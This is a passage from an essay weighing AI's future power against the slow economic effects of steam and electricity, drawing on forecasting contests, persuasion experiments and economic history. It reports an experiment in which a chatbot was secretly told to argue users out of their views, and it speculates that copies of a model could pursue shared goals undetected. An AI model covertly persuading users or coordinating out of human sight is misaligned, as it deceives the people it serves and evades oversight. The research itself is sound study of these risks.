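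They write that the limits are external "and should be", which is partly a recommendation. External limits hold only as long as somebody enforces them. Simon's example of executives who could no longer check the computer's investment decisions shows how such limits might fail without any scheming by the machine. Each time the computer did well, the firm would have a reason to check it less, and competitors who checked even less would add to the pressure. Distinguishing capability from power therefore doesn't show that power will lag far behind capability, but it does identify the moment to watch, which is when a bank, a ministry or an army gives a system authority that a person used to hold.

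### Minds that can be copied

Patel compares an AI with a person, then nations with other nations. A reader replying on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the first comparison does not fit AI. A company with one model can run thousands of copies, as many as its computers allow. The copies would be nearly identical except for what each was working on, and they might pursue shared goals in ways people would find hard to prevent or even detect.

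According to this reply, people need politicians because talents are spread across different people. A physicist may know what a country could build but not how to get anyone to build it, while a president may have the authority but no idea what to do with it. The two must find each other, agree and share the credit. Every copy of an AI trained on the right data could have both kinds of understanding. Bostrom had already allowed for such a possibility in his book, where he counted a large, well-organised group of lesser minds as one form of superintelligence.

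The reply uses Patel's own evidence against his conclusion. If intelligence brings benefits mainly through cooperation, then a population of machines that cooperate easily should benefit from it even more than a clever nation does. Human organisations put much of their effort into contracts, supervision and meetings, because their members have different aims and can't read one another's minds. Copies of a model might need far less of this. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Patel's automated firm is itself a collective of AI systems. The remaining question is whether its human owners stay in charge.

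Copying also has limits. A thousand copies of one mind may all make the same mistake. Each copy needs computing power, which somebody owns and can turn off. Most importantly, copying solves the problem of trust only among the copies. A voter or bank manager who doesn't trust one copy has no more reason to trust a thousand. However well Cortés's men worked together, they still needed tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and others to take one city.

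### A prediction about forecasting

Most of this dispute is about machines that don't yet exist, but Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction that people can check. They think AI can far surpass people at chess because human limitations matter so much there, but they argue that many other tasks involve too much randomness for anyone to do much better than skilled people already do. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at two of these tasks. One is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple software. The other is persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

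The tasks are well chosen, because a person who could foresee events and talk anyone into anything could reasonably be called powerful. However, Narayanan and Kapoor set no deadline for their predictions and did not say how large an advantage would count as meaningful. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their essay, describes the two predictions as already falsified or soon to be.

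The most direct comparison of AI and human forecasting comes from Metaculus, a website that runs regular contests between AI bots and a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals did somewhat better than the team scores suggest, since four of the ten finished above every bot.

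The same contest shows that more machines do not necessarily make a better team. When Metaculus combined the forecasts of all 274 bots, they lost to the professionals by about 12 points. However, the bots were different programs of very uneven quality, so the result does not test how well copies of one program would work together.

The other main test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. An AI system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) matched superforecasters on this test by November 2025, but it did worse than the consensus on a harder set of questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically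 distinguish several systems from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above superforecasters on market questions for the first time.

The institute itself acknowledged a weakness in these results: it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and was using statistics to extend the comparison to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams.

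Good Judgment also suspects some AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on some questions, and one older model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) allowed for the number of forecasters tested and found that none reliably did better than the price. The superforecasters' median forecast didn't either, so the market questions can't easily show whether the AI systems or the superforecasters are more skilful.

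Bots have also done well in open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot was in first place in the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August, with a person second. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equalled or beat the best people on ordinary questions, though the experts he spoke to thought it was still worse at conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Governments and companies need answers to conditional questions most, because they want to know what will follow from a decision.

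The forecasting prediction has held so far. In the fairest comparison available, machines have matched a trained human team but not beaten it. The comparison is imperfect because Metaculus asks about science, health and technology as well as geopolitics. The result also doesn't yet show which of the two theories is right, since Narayanan and Kapoor would expect AI to level off near the best human performance, while someone who extends the trend would expect it to reach that level and keep improving. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander said in July 2026 that he had never found a decisive refutation of the prediction, and that another two years should settle it.

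Alexander's post also describes a conversation with the founder of a forecasting company, who told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander asked whether it could multiply the money by the same factor again. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals had started using similar systems. Better forecasts brought wealth quickly, but the size of the market limited the winnings, and the advantage shrank once other people had it too.

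### Persuasion in the laboratory and in daily use

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven language models on more than 19,000 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. This doesn't show that they would outperform a good human persuader, who, unlike an advertisement, can respond to what people say.

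*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

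The AI won every time, even though the researchers made considerable efforts to help the humans. They held a tournament to find the most persuasive of 1,154 ordinary people. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

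| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the checkable factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those who made more claims changed more minds, and it mattered little whether the claims were true.

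People give up little by changing an opinion, so the fourth experiment measured donations instead. Participants talked with an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Whether this refutes the prediction depends on how literally one reads it. Donors gave up money they could have kept, but giving a few pence to a children's charity is far from acting against one's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor also allowed the humans simple tools, but these persuaders had only training and no software to help them write during the conversation. The literal prediction therefore remains untested, but the reasoning behind it looks much weaker, because skilled people turned out to be well short of the limit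 of persuasion, at least in writing. Persuasion by text resembles chess more than they expected, since a machine can win by doing more in the same time.

The effects also faded. When the researchers recontacted participants in the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, they gave people another chance to donate after about four and a half months and detected no effect from either the AI or the fundraisers.

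All these participants had agreed to sit through a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and gave 3,160 registered American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only where the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others had an ordinary chatbot for the whole period, and some of these then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued with them about the policy.

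Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities.

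But rarity explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions increased the share of people who saw at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. If those additional people had changed their views as much as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36), more than five times the actual effect. The messages themselves must also have been weak. The hidden argument was typically 54 words long, compared with 212 for the open one, and it appeared while the user was trying to do something else, so the scarcity of attention that Simon described probably limited its effect too.

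This experiment bears more directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power than on their prediction. The researchers confirmed that the same models could change people's minds about basic income when people discussed it with them, but in ordinary use the chatbot lacked people to discuss it with. The experiment doesn't test the prediction, because it had no human persuaders to compare with the machine and asked nobody to act against their own interest.

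A company determined to persuade people might have a larger effect, since Velez and colleagues tested a restrained instruction on a single issue and did not retrain the model to be more persuasive. Even a shift of 1 point could decide a close election. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that influence will go to whoever can afford the best systems or, if everyone can afford them, to the few companies that supply them and choose which positions they will argue for. Power would then belong to the people who control a persuasive machine, much as it belonged to the owner of a steam-powered mill.

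Such companies would still risk losing users. Participants in the hidden campaign were a little more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company that wanted more influence would have to bring up politics more often or argue harder, and either would make its campaign easier to detect.

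## Steam power and the British Industrial Revolution

Economic historians have estimated how many steam engines Britain had, what they cost to run and how much they added to output. Their figures roughly support Simon's 150 years. They also suggest that for most of that time steam engines cost too much to run in most places, a cause Simon did not stress.

### From mine pumps to steamships

Coal mines that reach below the water table flood constantly. One colliery in Warwickshire used 500 horses to lift the water out, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018). Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger who supplied the mines, built an engine to do the same work. It filled a cylinder with steam, then sprayed in cold water, which condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum. Air pressure pushed a piston down, and a beam attached to the piston worked the pump.

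Cooling the cylinder at every stroke wasted a great deal of heat, because the next charge of steam had to warm the metal again. In 1769 James Watt patented a way to condense the steam in a separate cold vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. He later made the engine turn a wheel, so it could drive machinery as well as pumps.

Both engines used steam at low pressure. Around 1800 Richard Trevithick built one in which high-pressure steam pushed the piston and then escaped into the air. It needed no condenser, which made it cheap to install and small enough to put on wheels, but according to Nuvolari's *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*, it burned about 25% more coal than Watt's. Engineers in Cornwall used high pressure to save coal by letting steam into the cylinder for only part of the stroke and allowing it to expand for the rest. Cornish tin mines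 were far from any coalfield, so their owners cared about fuel more than most. Engineers elsewhere discussed the savings at once, but Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009) found in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* that few adopted the design. Textile mills had to wait until the early 1840s for a better boiler.

Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. Watt's needed 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century 2. A mill that ran a ten-horsepower engine for 12 hours a day, 300 days a year, would burn about 480 tons of coal a year with a Newcomen engine, 200 with one of Watt's and 80 with a high-pressure engine.

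A colliery could afford to run a Newcomen engine because it had its own coal, some of it too poor to sell. Other users had to pay to transport it. If coal cost 5 shillings a ton beside the mine and 30 shillings in a distant town (invented prices), a year's fuel for Watt's engine would cost £50 beside the mine and £300 in the town. The high-pressure engine would cut the town fuel bill to £120. A mill owner with a good water wheel, which burned no fuel, might sensibly have refused steam at £300 a year but accepted it at £120.

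Every ton of coal a steamship carried took the place of cargo, so steamers worked rivers and short crossings decades before they replaced sailing ships on the longest routes. Railways spread much faster. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track.

### How much steam added to growth

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts calculated steam power's effect on productivity. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) describes his method and his data, which come mostly from John Kanefsky's research on British power sources. The costs below are for a textile mill in a region with cheap coal, except the 1760 figure, which is for a Newcomen engine at a mine.

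| Year | Steam horsepower in Britain | Water horsepower in Britain | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 (cost for 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 |

In 1800, three decades after Watt's patent, water still supplied more than three times as much power as steam. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills had almost half of all the steam power, and farms had hardly any.

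Crafts used growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. Steam could contribute by giving each worker more engine power or by making that power cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, steam horsepower per worker in stationary engines grew by 3.9% a year, and income from the engines was about 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Over the same period, the yearly cost of a horsepower, adjusted for inflation, fell by £3.9. Across 9.66 million horsepower, that saved nearly £38 million, or 1.84% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced in a year. Spread over 40 years, the saving adds another 0.05 points a year.

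Crafts made similar calculations for railways. In the published version, Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, concludes that steam contributed little before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeats the estimates. Steam added 0.01 points a year to the growth of output per worker from 1760 to 1800 and 0.02 from 1800 to 1830. It then added 0.20 until 1850, 0.41 until 1870 and 0.31 until 1910. (The 2003 draft had slightly lower figures for the last two periods, but the same peak.)

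In total, steam had raised output per worker by only about 1% by 1830, more than a century after Newcomen's engine. By 1910 the increase had reached roughly a quarter.

The estimates leave out gains that engine owners did not pay for, such as the advantages of clustering factories in cities. Crafts argues that these were small before 1850. Inventors had designed the main textile machines for other sources of power, and Manchester and Birmingham had grown up on canals. Later engines supplied power more smoothly and economically, and probably did more to encourage large factories. Including such gains would therefore raise the late peak without moving it. The estimates also don't measure how much poorer Britain would have been without steam, because investors would have spent their money on something else.

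The lag was about 150 years from Newcomen to the peak, as Simon said, or about 80 from Watt to the first large effect, by Crafts's count. Much of the delay came from the time it took to improve the engine, which Crafts attributes to the primitive science and technology of the time, so these lags do not show that people were slow to adopt a good machine. Steam power cost a mill as much per horsepower in 1830 as in 1800, and manufacturers who stayed with water were mostly making the right choice. Engineers had no theory of heat to explain why high pressure saved fuel until about 1850. Steam spread quickly once they had improved it, and railways took only about two decades to connect the main cities. A society that could do research faster might have had a much shorter steam revolution, though it would still have had to lay the track.

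### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, whose family had a share in a Manchester cotton firm, wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) found support for this in the national figures. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. The rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

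Both the output and the wage figures are disputed. Crafts recalculated the growth of output per worker with newer data. The 12% figure for wages comes from the historian Charles Feinstein, and it rises to 18% with Allen's own cost-of-living index. Gregory Clark, who uses different prices, finds that wages kept up with output. *Unreal wages* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) also finds faster wage growth. It studies workers hired by the year, because a daily wage is a poor guide to income when the number of days worked is unknown.

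| Growth from 1780 to 1840 | |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 38% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's earnings with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two highest wage series. Allen argues that some of Clark's changes made the price index worse, and that even Clark's series contains a pause in wage growth. Part of the increase that Humphries and Weisdorf found may come from working more days rather than from better pay for the same work. On the figures Crafts accepts, output per worker still grew about twice as fast as workers' standard of living.

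When output per worker grows faster than wages, the gain may go to customers rather than employers. Suppose the workers in a mill make 100 yards of cloth, which sells for £100, and are paid £60. New machines let them make 200 yards, but the price halves, so the mill still takes in £100 and pays £60. Output per worker has doubled and the workers' share of revenue hasn't changed, but the gain has gone to people who buy a lot of cloth, and workers who spend their wages on bread and rent are no better off.

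Cotton goods made up 42% of Britain's exports by 1814–16, and their price was falling fast. By 1840 a given quantity of British exports bought about 44% less abroad than in 1801, so foreign customers received part of the benefit of industrialisation. When Crafts measured wages against the prices of what Britain produced, instead of what workers bought, he found that labour's share of national income was 61% in 1770 and 60% in 1860. The share going to profits rose from 17% to 31%, but almost all of that increase came from landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%. Crafts describes this as a redistribution from the old rich to the new.

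Allen's 2009 figures show labour's share of income falling to 44% by 1860. His later work, based on tables of social classes compiled at the time, puts it at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow growth in living standards than for a fall in labour's share. Steam can't have been the main cause of either, since it had added so little to output by 1830. Most of the early gains came from other machines, many driven by water.

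### The handloom weavers and the Luddites

Some workers lost almost everything, which national averages don't show. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how cotton weavers gained from one machine and were then ruined by another. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn by hand took more than 50,000 hours. By about 1795, powered spinning machines had cut this to 300 hours. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, and merchants needed people to weave it. Handloom weaving was easy to learn and could be done at home, so thousands took it up, including many former spinners. Weavers' average earnings rose from 75 old pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805 (240 old pence made a pound).

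Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that these high earnings led to the weavers' downfall by making even a poor machine worth developing. Edmund Cartwright spent about £30,000 on power looms in the 1780s and 1790s without making a profitable one. William Horrocks's loom of 1803 was profitable, although it averaged only 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, compared with 65 for a good handloom weaver. But a factory could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hire women to tend it for less than a handloom weaver earned. A new machine for preparing the yarn also allowed one woman and an assistant to run two looms. By 1860 power looms averaged 200 passes a minute.

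Handloom weavers' earnings were back to 75 pence by 1830. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of about 281 pounds of food around 1800, but only 103 pounds by the early 1820s. Yet more than 200,000 handloom weavers remained in the early 1830s. Some refused to give up their independence for factory discipline, but the larger problem was a lack of other work. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820. By 1850, just 43,000 handloom weavers were left.

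Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' earnings, but the timing suggests it was not the only cause. Earnings more than halved between 1806 and 1820, when Britain had only 14,150 power looms. If each loom worked as fast as a good weaver for 13 hours a day, six days a week, the looms could have replaced about 23,000 of the 240,000 handloom weavers. The number of handloom weavers had also grown by 56,000 since 1806, which must have pushed down their pay. The power loom better explains why earnings never recovered.

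The Luddites broke machines in the Midlands and the north of England between 1811 and 1816 for a range of reasons. In Nottinghamshire they smashed stocking frames, which were worked by hand and had been in use for two centuries, in disputes over pay and shoddy goods. In Yorkshire they attacked machines for finishing woollen cloth, and in Lancashire crowds attacked power-loom mills. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January.

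Workers had also rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but they soon stopped because displaced spinners could find work in the weaving boom. The later machine-breakers had no similar boom to give them work. Whether people accepted a machine seems to have depended on what other work they could find, and hardly at all on how well the machine worked.

### Why wages eventually rose

David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He changed his mind in 1821, writing in a new chapter for the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* that replacing workers with machines "is often very injurious" to the workers.

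In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 spent on wages each year. His workers produce goods worth £15,000, so he makes £2,000 in profit. One year he has half of them build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine and goods worth £7,500 each. After he spends his usual £2,000 on himself, he has only £5,500 left for wages. If the machine keeps his profit at £2,000, he has no reason to mind that he now employs less than half as many people.

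Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind, since he entered Parliament in 1819 and served on a committee on poverty. This is plausible, but they admit that nobody has found a particular moment when he changed his mind, and the chapter does not mention handloom weavers. Ricardo didn't want to discourage machinery. He expected capitalists to save more as goods became cheaper, and he thought their savings would eventually employ as many people as before. He warned that if a country refused to use machines, its capital would go abroad.

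Acemoglu and Johnson explain the two phases of wage growth by the direction of technology and the balance of power between workers and employers. A firm hires according to how much one more worker would add to output, and that amount can fall even while output per worker rises. If a mill replaces 90 of its 100 weavers with machines and makes the same amount of cloth, output per worker is ten times higher, but the mill has no use for an eleventh weaver. Wages tend to rise when technology creates new tasks for people, as railways and engineering did on a large scale after about 1850. Workers must also be able to claim a share of the gains. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, the law restricted unions, and employers agreed not to hire one another's former workers. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, wages grew along with profits once unions gained strength and more men could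 vote.

The dates fit the argument about new tasks better than the one about bargaining. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves report wide agreement that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. Parliament gave the vote to large numbers of urban working men only in 1867, and secured the legal position of unions only in 1871. Political power therefore can't have started the rise in wages, though it may help explain why wages grew faster than output per worker later in the century.

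Allen's explanation does not depend on a change in bargaining power. In his model, new techniques needed more equipment, and growing cities needed more houses. Firms could not easily substitute labour for capital, so capital was scarce and profits rose. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers saved almost nothing. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital for the new techniques, and wages began to rise with output. This is close to the recovery that Ricardo had predicted.

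Population growth made the shortage of capital worse. When Allen ran his model without it, the pause almost disappeared. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so it can't be the whole explanation. Crafts gives population even more weight. He estimates that before industrialisation Britain could support population growth of about 0.5% a year without wages falling. From 1770 to 1820 the population grew by 1.13% a year, which in earlier times would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead they rose by almost 12%, so he thinks this small rise was a good result.

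Allen's model reproduces the timing of the change well, although he fitted it only to income shares in 1770 and 1860. Its weakness is that he built it to explain a fall in labour's share that Crafts's newer figures do not show. Slow productivity growth and a fast-growing population may be enough to explain what happened to the average wage. Acemoglu and Johnson are more convincing on who lost out from the change. In 1808 the House of Commons rejected a minimum wage for weavers, hardly any of whom could vote for its members. As the country grew richer, it could have afforded to compensate them, but nobody in authority was required to do so.

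Not all machine owners prospered either. Richard Arkwright made a fortune from spinning, while Samuel Crompton, who invented a better spinning machine, died poor. Competition soon passed much of an invention's gains on to customers, unless the owner had an enforceable patent or a large market share.

### Gunboats and empire

Steam brought military power much sooner than economic growth. European sailing ships had dominated the oceans for three centuries, but they were too clumsy to go far up rivers, so many colonies were confined to the coast. Small steamboats could travel against the current. According to Saylor Academy's *Facilitating Imperialism through Advanced Technologies*, the East India Company, which governed much of India for Britain, used steamships in its war against Burma in 1824. At that time, steam was adding about 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth.

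A few of these boats helped Britain win the Opium War of 1839–42, which it fought after China tried to stop British merchants from selling opium there. The East India Company sent the Nemesis, an iron steamer with a shallow draught, which could enter rivers and attack Chinese war junks whatever the wind. In 1842 steamers towed large sailing warships up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. The British captured the city, and China agreed to their terms within weeks. *Imperialism and War Technology*, which summarises a 1979 article by the historian Daniel Headrick, calls the steamboat a major factor in the victory.

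The Nemesis had engines of about 120 horsepower, less than a thousandth of the steam power in Britain in 1830. Steam raises a country's productivity only when thousands of firms each find an engine profitable, but a government can win a battle with a few engines in the right place, and it can accept fuel costs that would ruin a mill. China's dependence on one canal also let a small fleet do enormous damage, much as the capture of one emperor had helped Cortés.

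But the fleet depended on an organisation Britain had built long before. The East India Company had tax revenue from India, its own army and ports where ships could refuel. Most of the heavy guns were on the navy's sailing ships, and many of the soldiers were Indian. Britain also recovered some of the war's cost, because the peace treaty required China to pay 21 million silver dollars. Without coal depots, troops and a government behind them, the owner of the Nemesis could have raided a few harbours but not forced an emperor to agree to a treaty.

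Steamboats were of limited use in Africa until Europeans could survive the journey. Disease killed most of the Europeans on a steamboat expedition up the Niger in 1832. In 1854, every European on another expedition survived after taking regular doses of quinine against malaria. Headrick also counts telegraph cables, railways, the Suez Canal and quick-firing guns among the tools of conquest. According to a 2017 review of his work, published on the blog Restating the Obvious, he considers information and organisation more decisive than any machine.

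The same review reports that conquest soon became more expensive. Britain had conquered India cheaply, but France spent heavily to conquer Algeria, which it invaded in 1830. Opponents could learn European methods and buy European weapons. In 1896 an Ethiopian army defeated the Italians at Adwa, partly with rifles Italy had supplied.

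## Electricity in American factories and homes

Steam spread slowly because for about a century most users found it too expensive to run. The delay with electricity is harder to explain. Good motors were on sale within a few years of the first central power stations, yet American factories took about four decades to benefit much from them.

Thomas Edison's companies opened stations in London and New York in 1882 and sold electricity to customers nearby, mainly for lighting. Factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. Those motors usually produced less than one horsepower, but in 1885 Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, introduced larger, reliable ones. Edison's company encouraged customers to buy them because its generators were little used in the daytime. Still, according to an article on History News Network, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found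 little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

### Four ways to drive a factory

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. It turned metal shafts, typically three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts connected these to shorter shafts, and more belts ran down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. The shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. Builders built factories several storeys high to keep the machines near the engine, and the belts between floors ran through holes that also let fire spread.

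The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500, using electricity from a dam upriver. This arrangement saved money for mills that could now use distant water power, and for small workshops, since small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. A large factory with an efficient steam engine had little reason to change. Some owners kept the arrangement for a long time, and a shoe factory in Maine was still using it in 1962.

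In the 1890s some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. A foreman could stop one group without stopping the others, and a breakdown affected only one workshop. Factories that made this change typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. They could also put related machines together, or build workshops in separate wings, but the machines in each group still had to line up with a shaft.

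Putting a motor on every machine removed the last of the shafts and saved more energy, but it usually cost more to install. Machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so they could share a fairly small motor. Separate motors each had to handle their own machine's heaviest load, so together they often needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor.

Factories recovered the cost of the extra motors in other ways. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, install cranes where the belts had been and let in daylight through the roof. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. Manufacturers reported that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers, according to a 1901 summary by the engineer F. B. Crocker. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and those with disappointing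 results may have been less eager to report them.

Wires lose little power over the length of a building, so a factory no longer had to be compact. Its walls also no longer had to support heavy shafts. So manufacturers could put up lighter, single-storey buildings in which materials moved steadily from one machine to the next, as David and Wright (2003) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*. Motors that each drove a group of machines had already made layouts more flexible, but managers could arrange machines purely by the order of production only when each machine had its own motor.

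Energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a factory's output, while moving materials took more than 20% of the average wage bill. A hypothetical factory that spends $100, including $2 on energy and $30 on wages, would save 50 cents by cutting its energy use by a quarter. If handling materials takes a fifth of the wages, or $6, a layout that halves this work would save $3. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

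### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures show how far electricity had spread before manufacturing productivity began to rise quickly. The first column of figures gives electric motors' share of the power capacity for driving factory machinery. The other two are indexes in which 1899 is 100.

| Year | Electric share | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
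| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

If all factory machinery would eventually run on electricity, the shares for 1899 and 1929 imply that adoption would take about 31 years to go from 10% to 90%. That is fairly slow, and productivity gains came even more slowly. Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years when electricity took over half of factory power, then by 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for decades, also rose sharply in the 1920s, as one would expect if factories were getting more out of the same buildings and machines.

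Devine concludes that separate motors became the usual method only after the First World War, which fits the timing of the surge. He had to infer this because most surveys at the time did not record how factories distributed their power. Engineers were still arguing for shared motors in 1926, and machine tool makers were slow to design their products around a motor.

David and Wright point out that the surge was unusually broad. Total factor productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 major manufacturing groups. The exception was transport equipment, where it had already been growing exceptionally fast. This suggests a common cause rather than separate inventions that happened to coincide, and electricity is an obvious candidate.

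Other changes besides electricity also affected all of manufacturing. More than a million Europeans a year had been emigrating to the United States before 1914, but the war interrupted this immigration and Congress then restricted it. By the early 1920s hourly wages had risen 50% to 70% more than prices over a decade, so employers had a strong reason to use labour better. Henry Ford had also been open about how his moving assembly line worked, and other manufacturers copied it. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) cites estimates that electricity accounted for between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity in the 1920s. That is a very large effect for one technology, but by these estimates at least half of the growth had other causes.

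### Paul David's explanation for the delay

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example of a slow technological revolution. In his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, he argued that factory electrification matured only in the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened, and that economists should therefore be patient about computers.

Electricity spread slowly partly because old factories were still worth running. Suppose an old mill can make a yard of cloth for 9 cents in wages, fuel and materials. A new electric mill could do it for 7 cents, but it would also have to earn 3 cents a yard to pay for its building and machines. Its total cost would be 10 cents, so the owner of the old mill does better to keep using it. Someone who has no mill and must pay for a building either way should choose electricity. Under these conditions,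 a better technology spreads mainly through new factories, and the old ones can last for decades.

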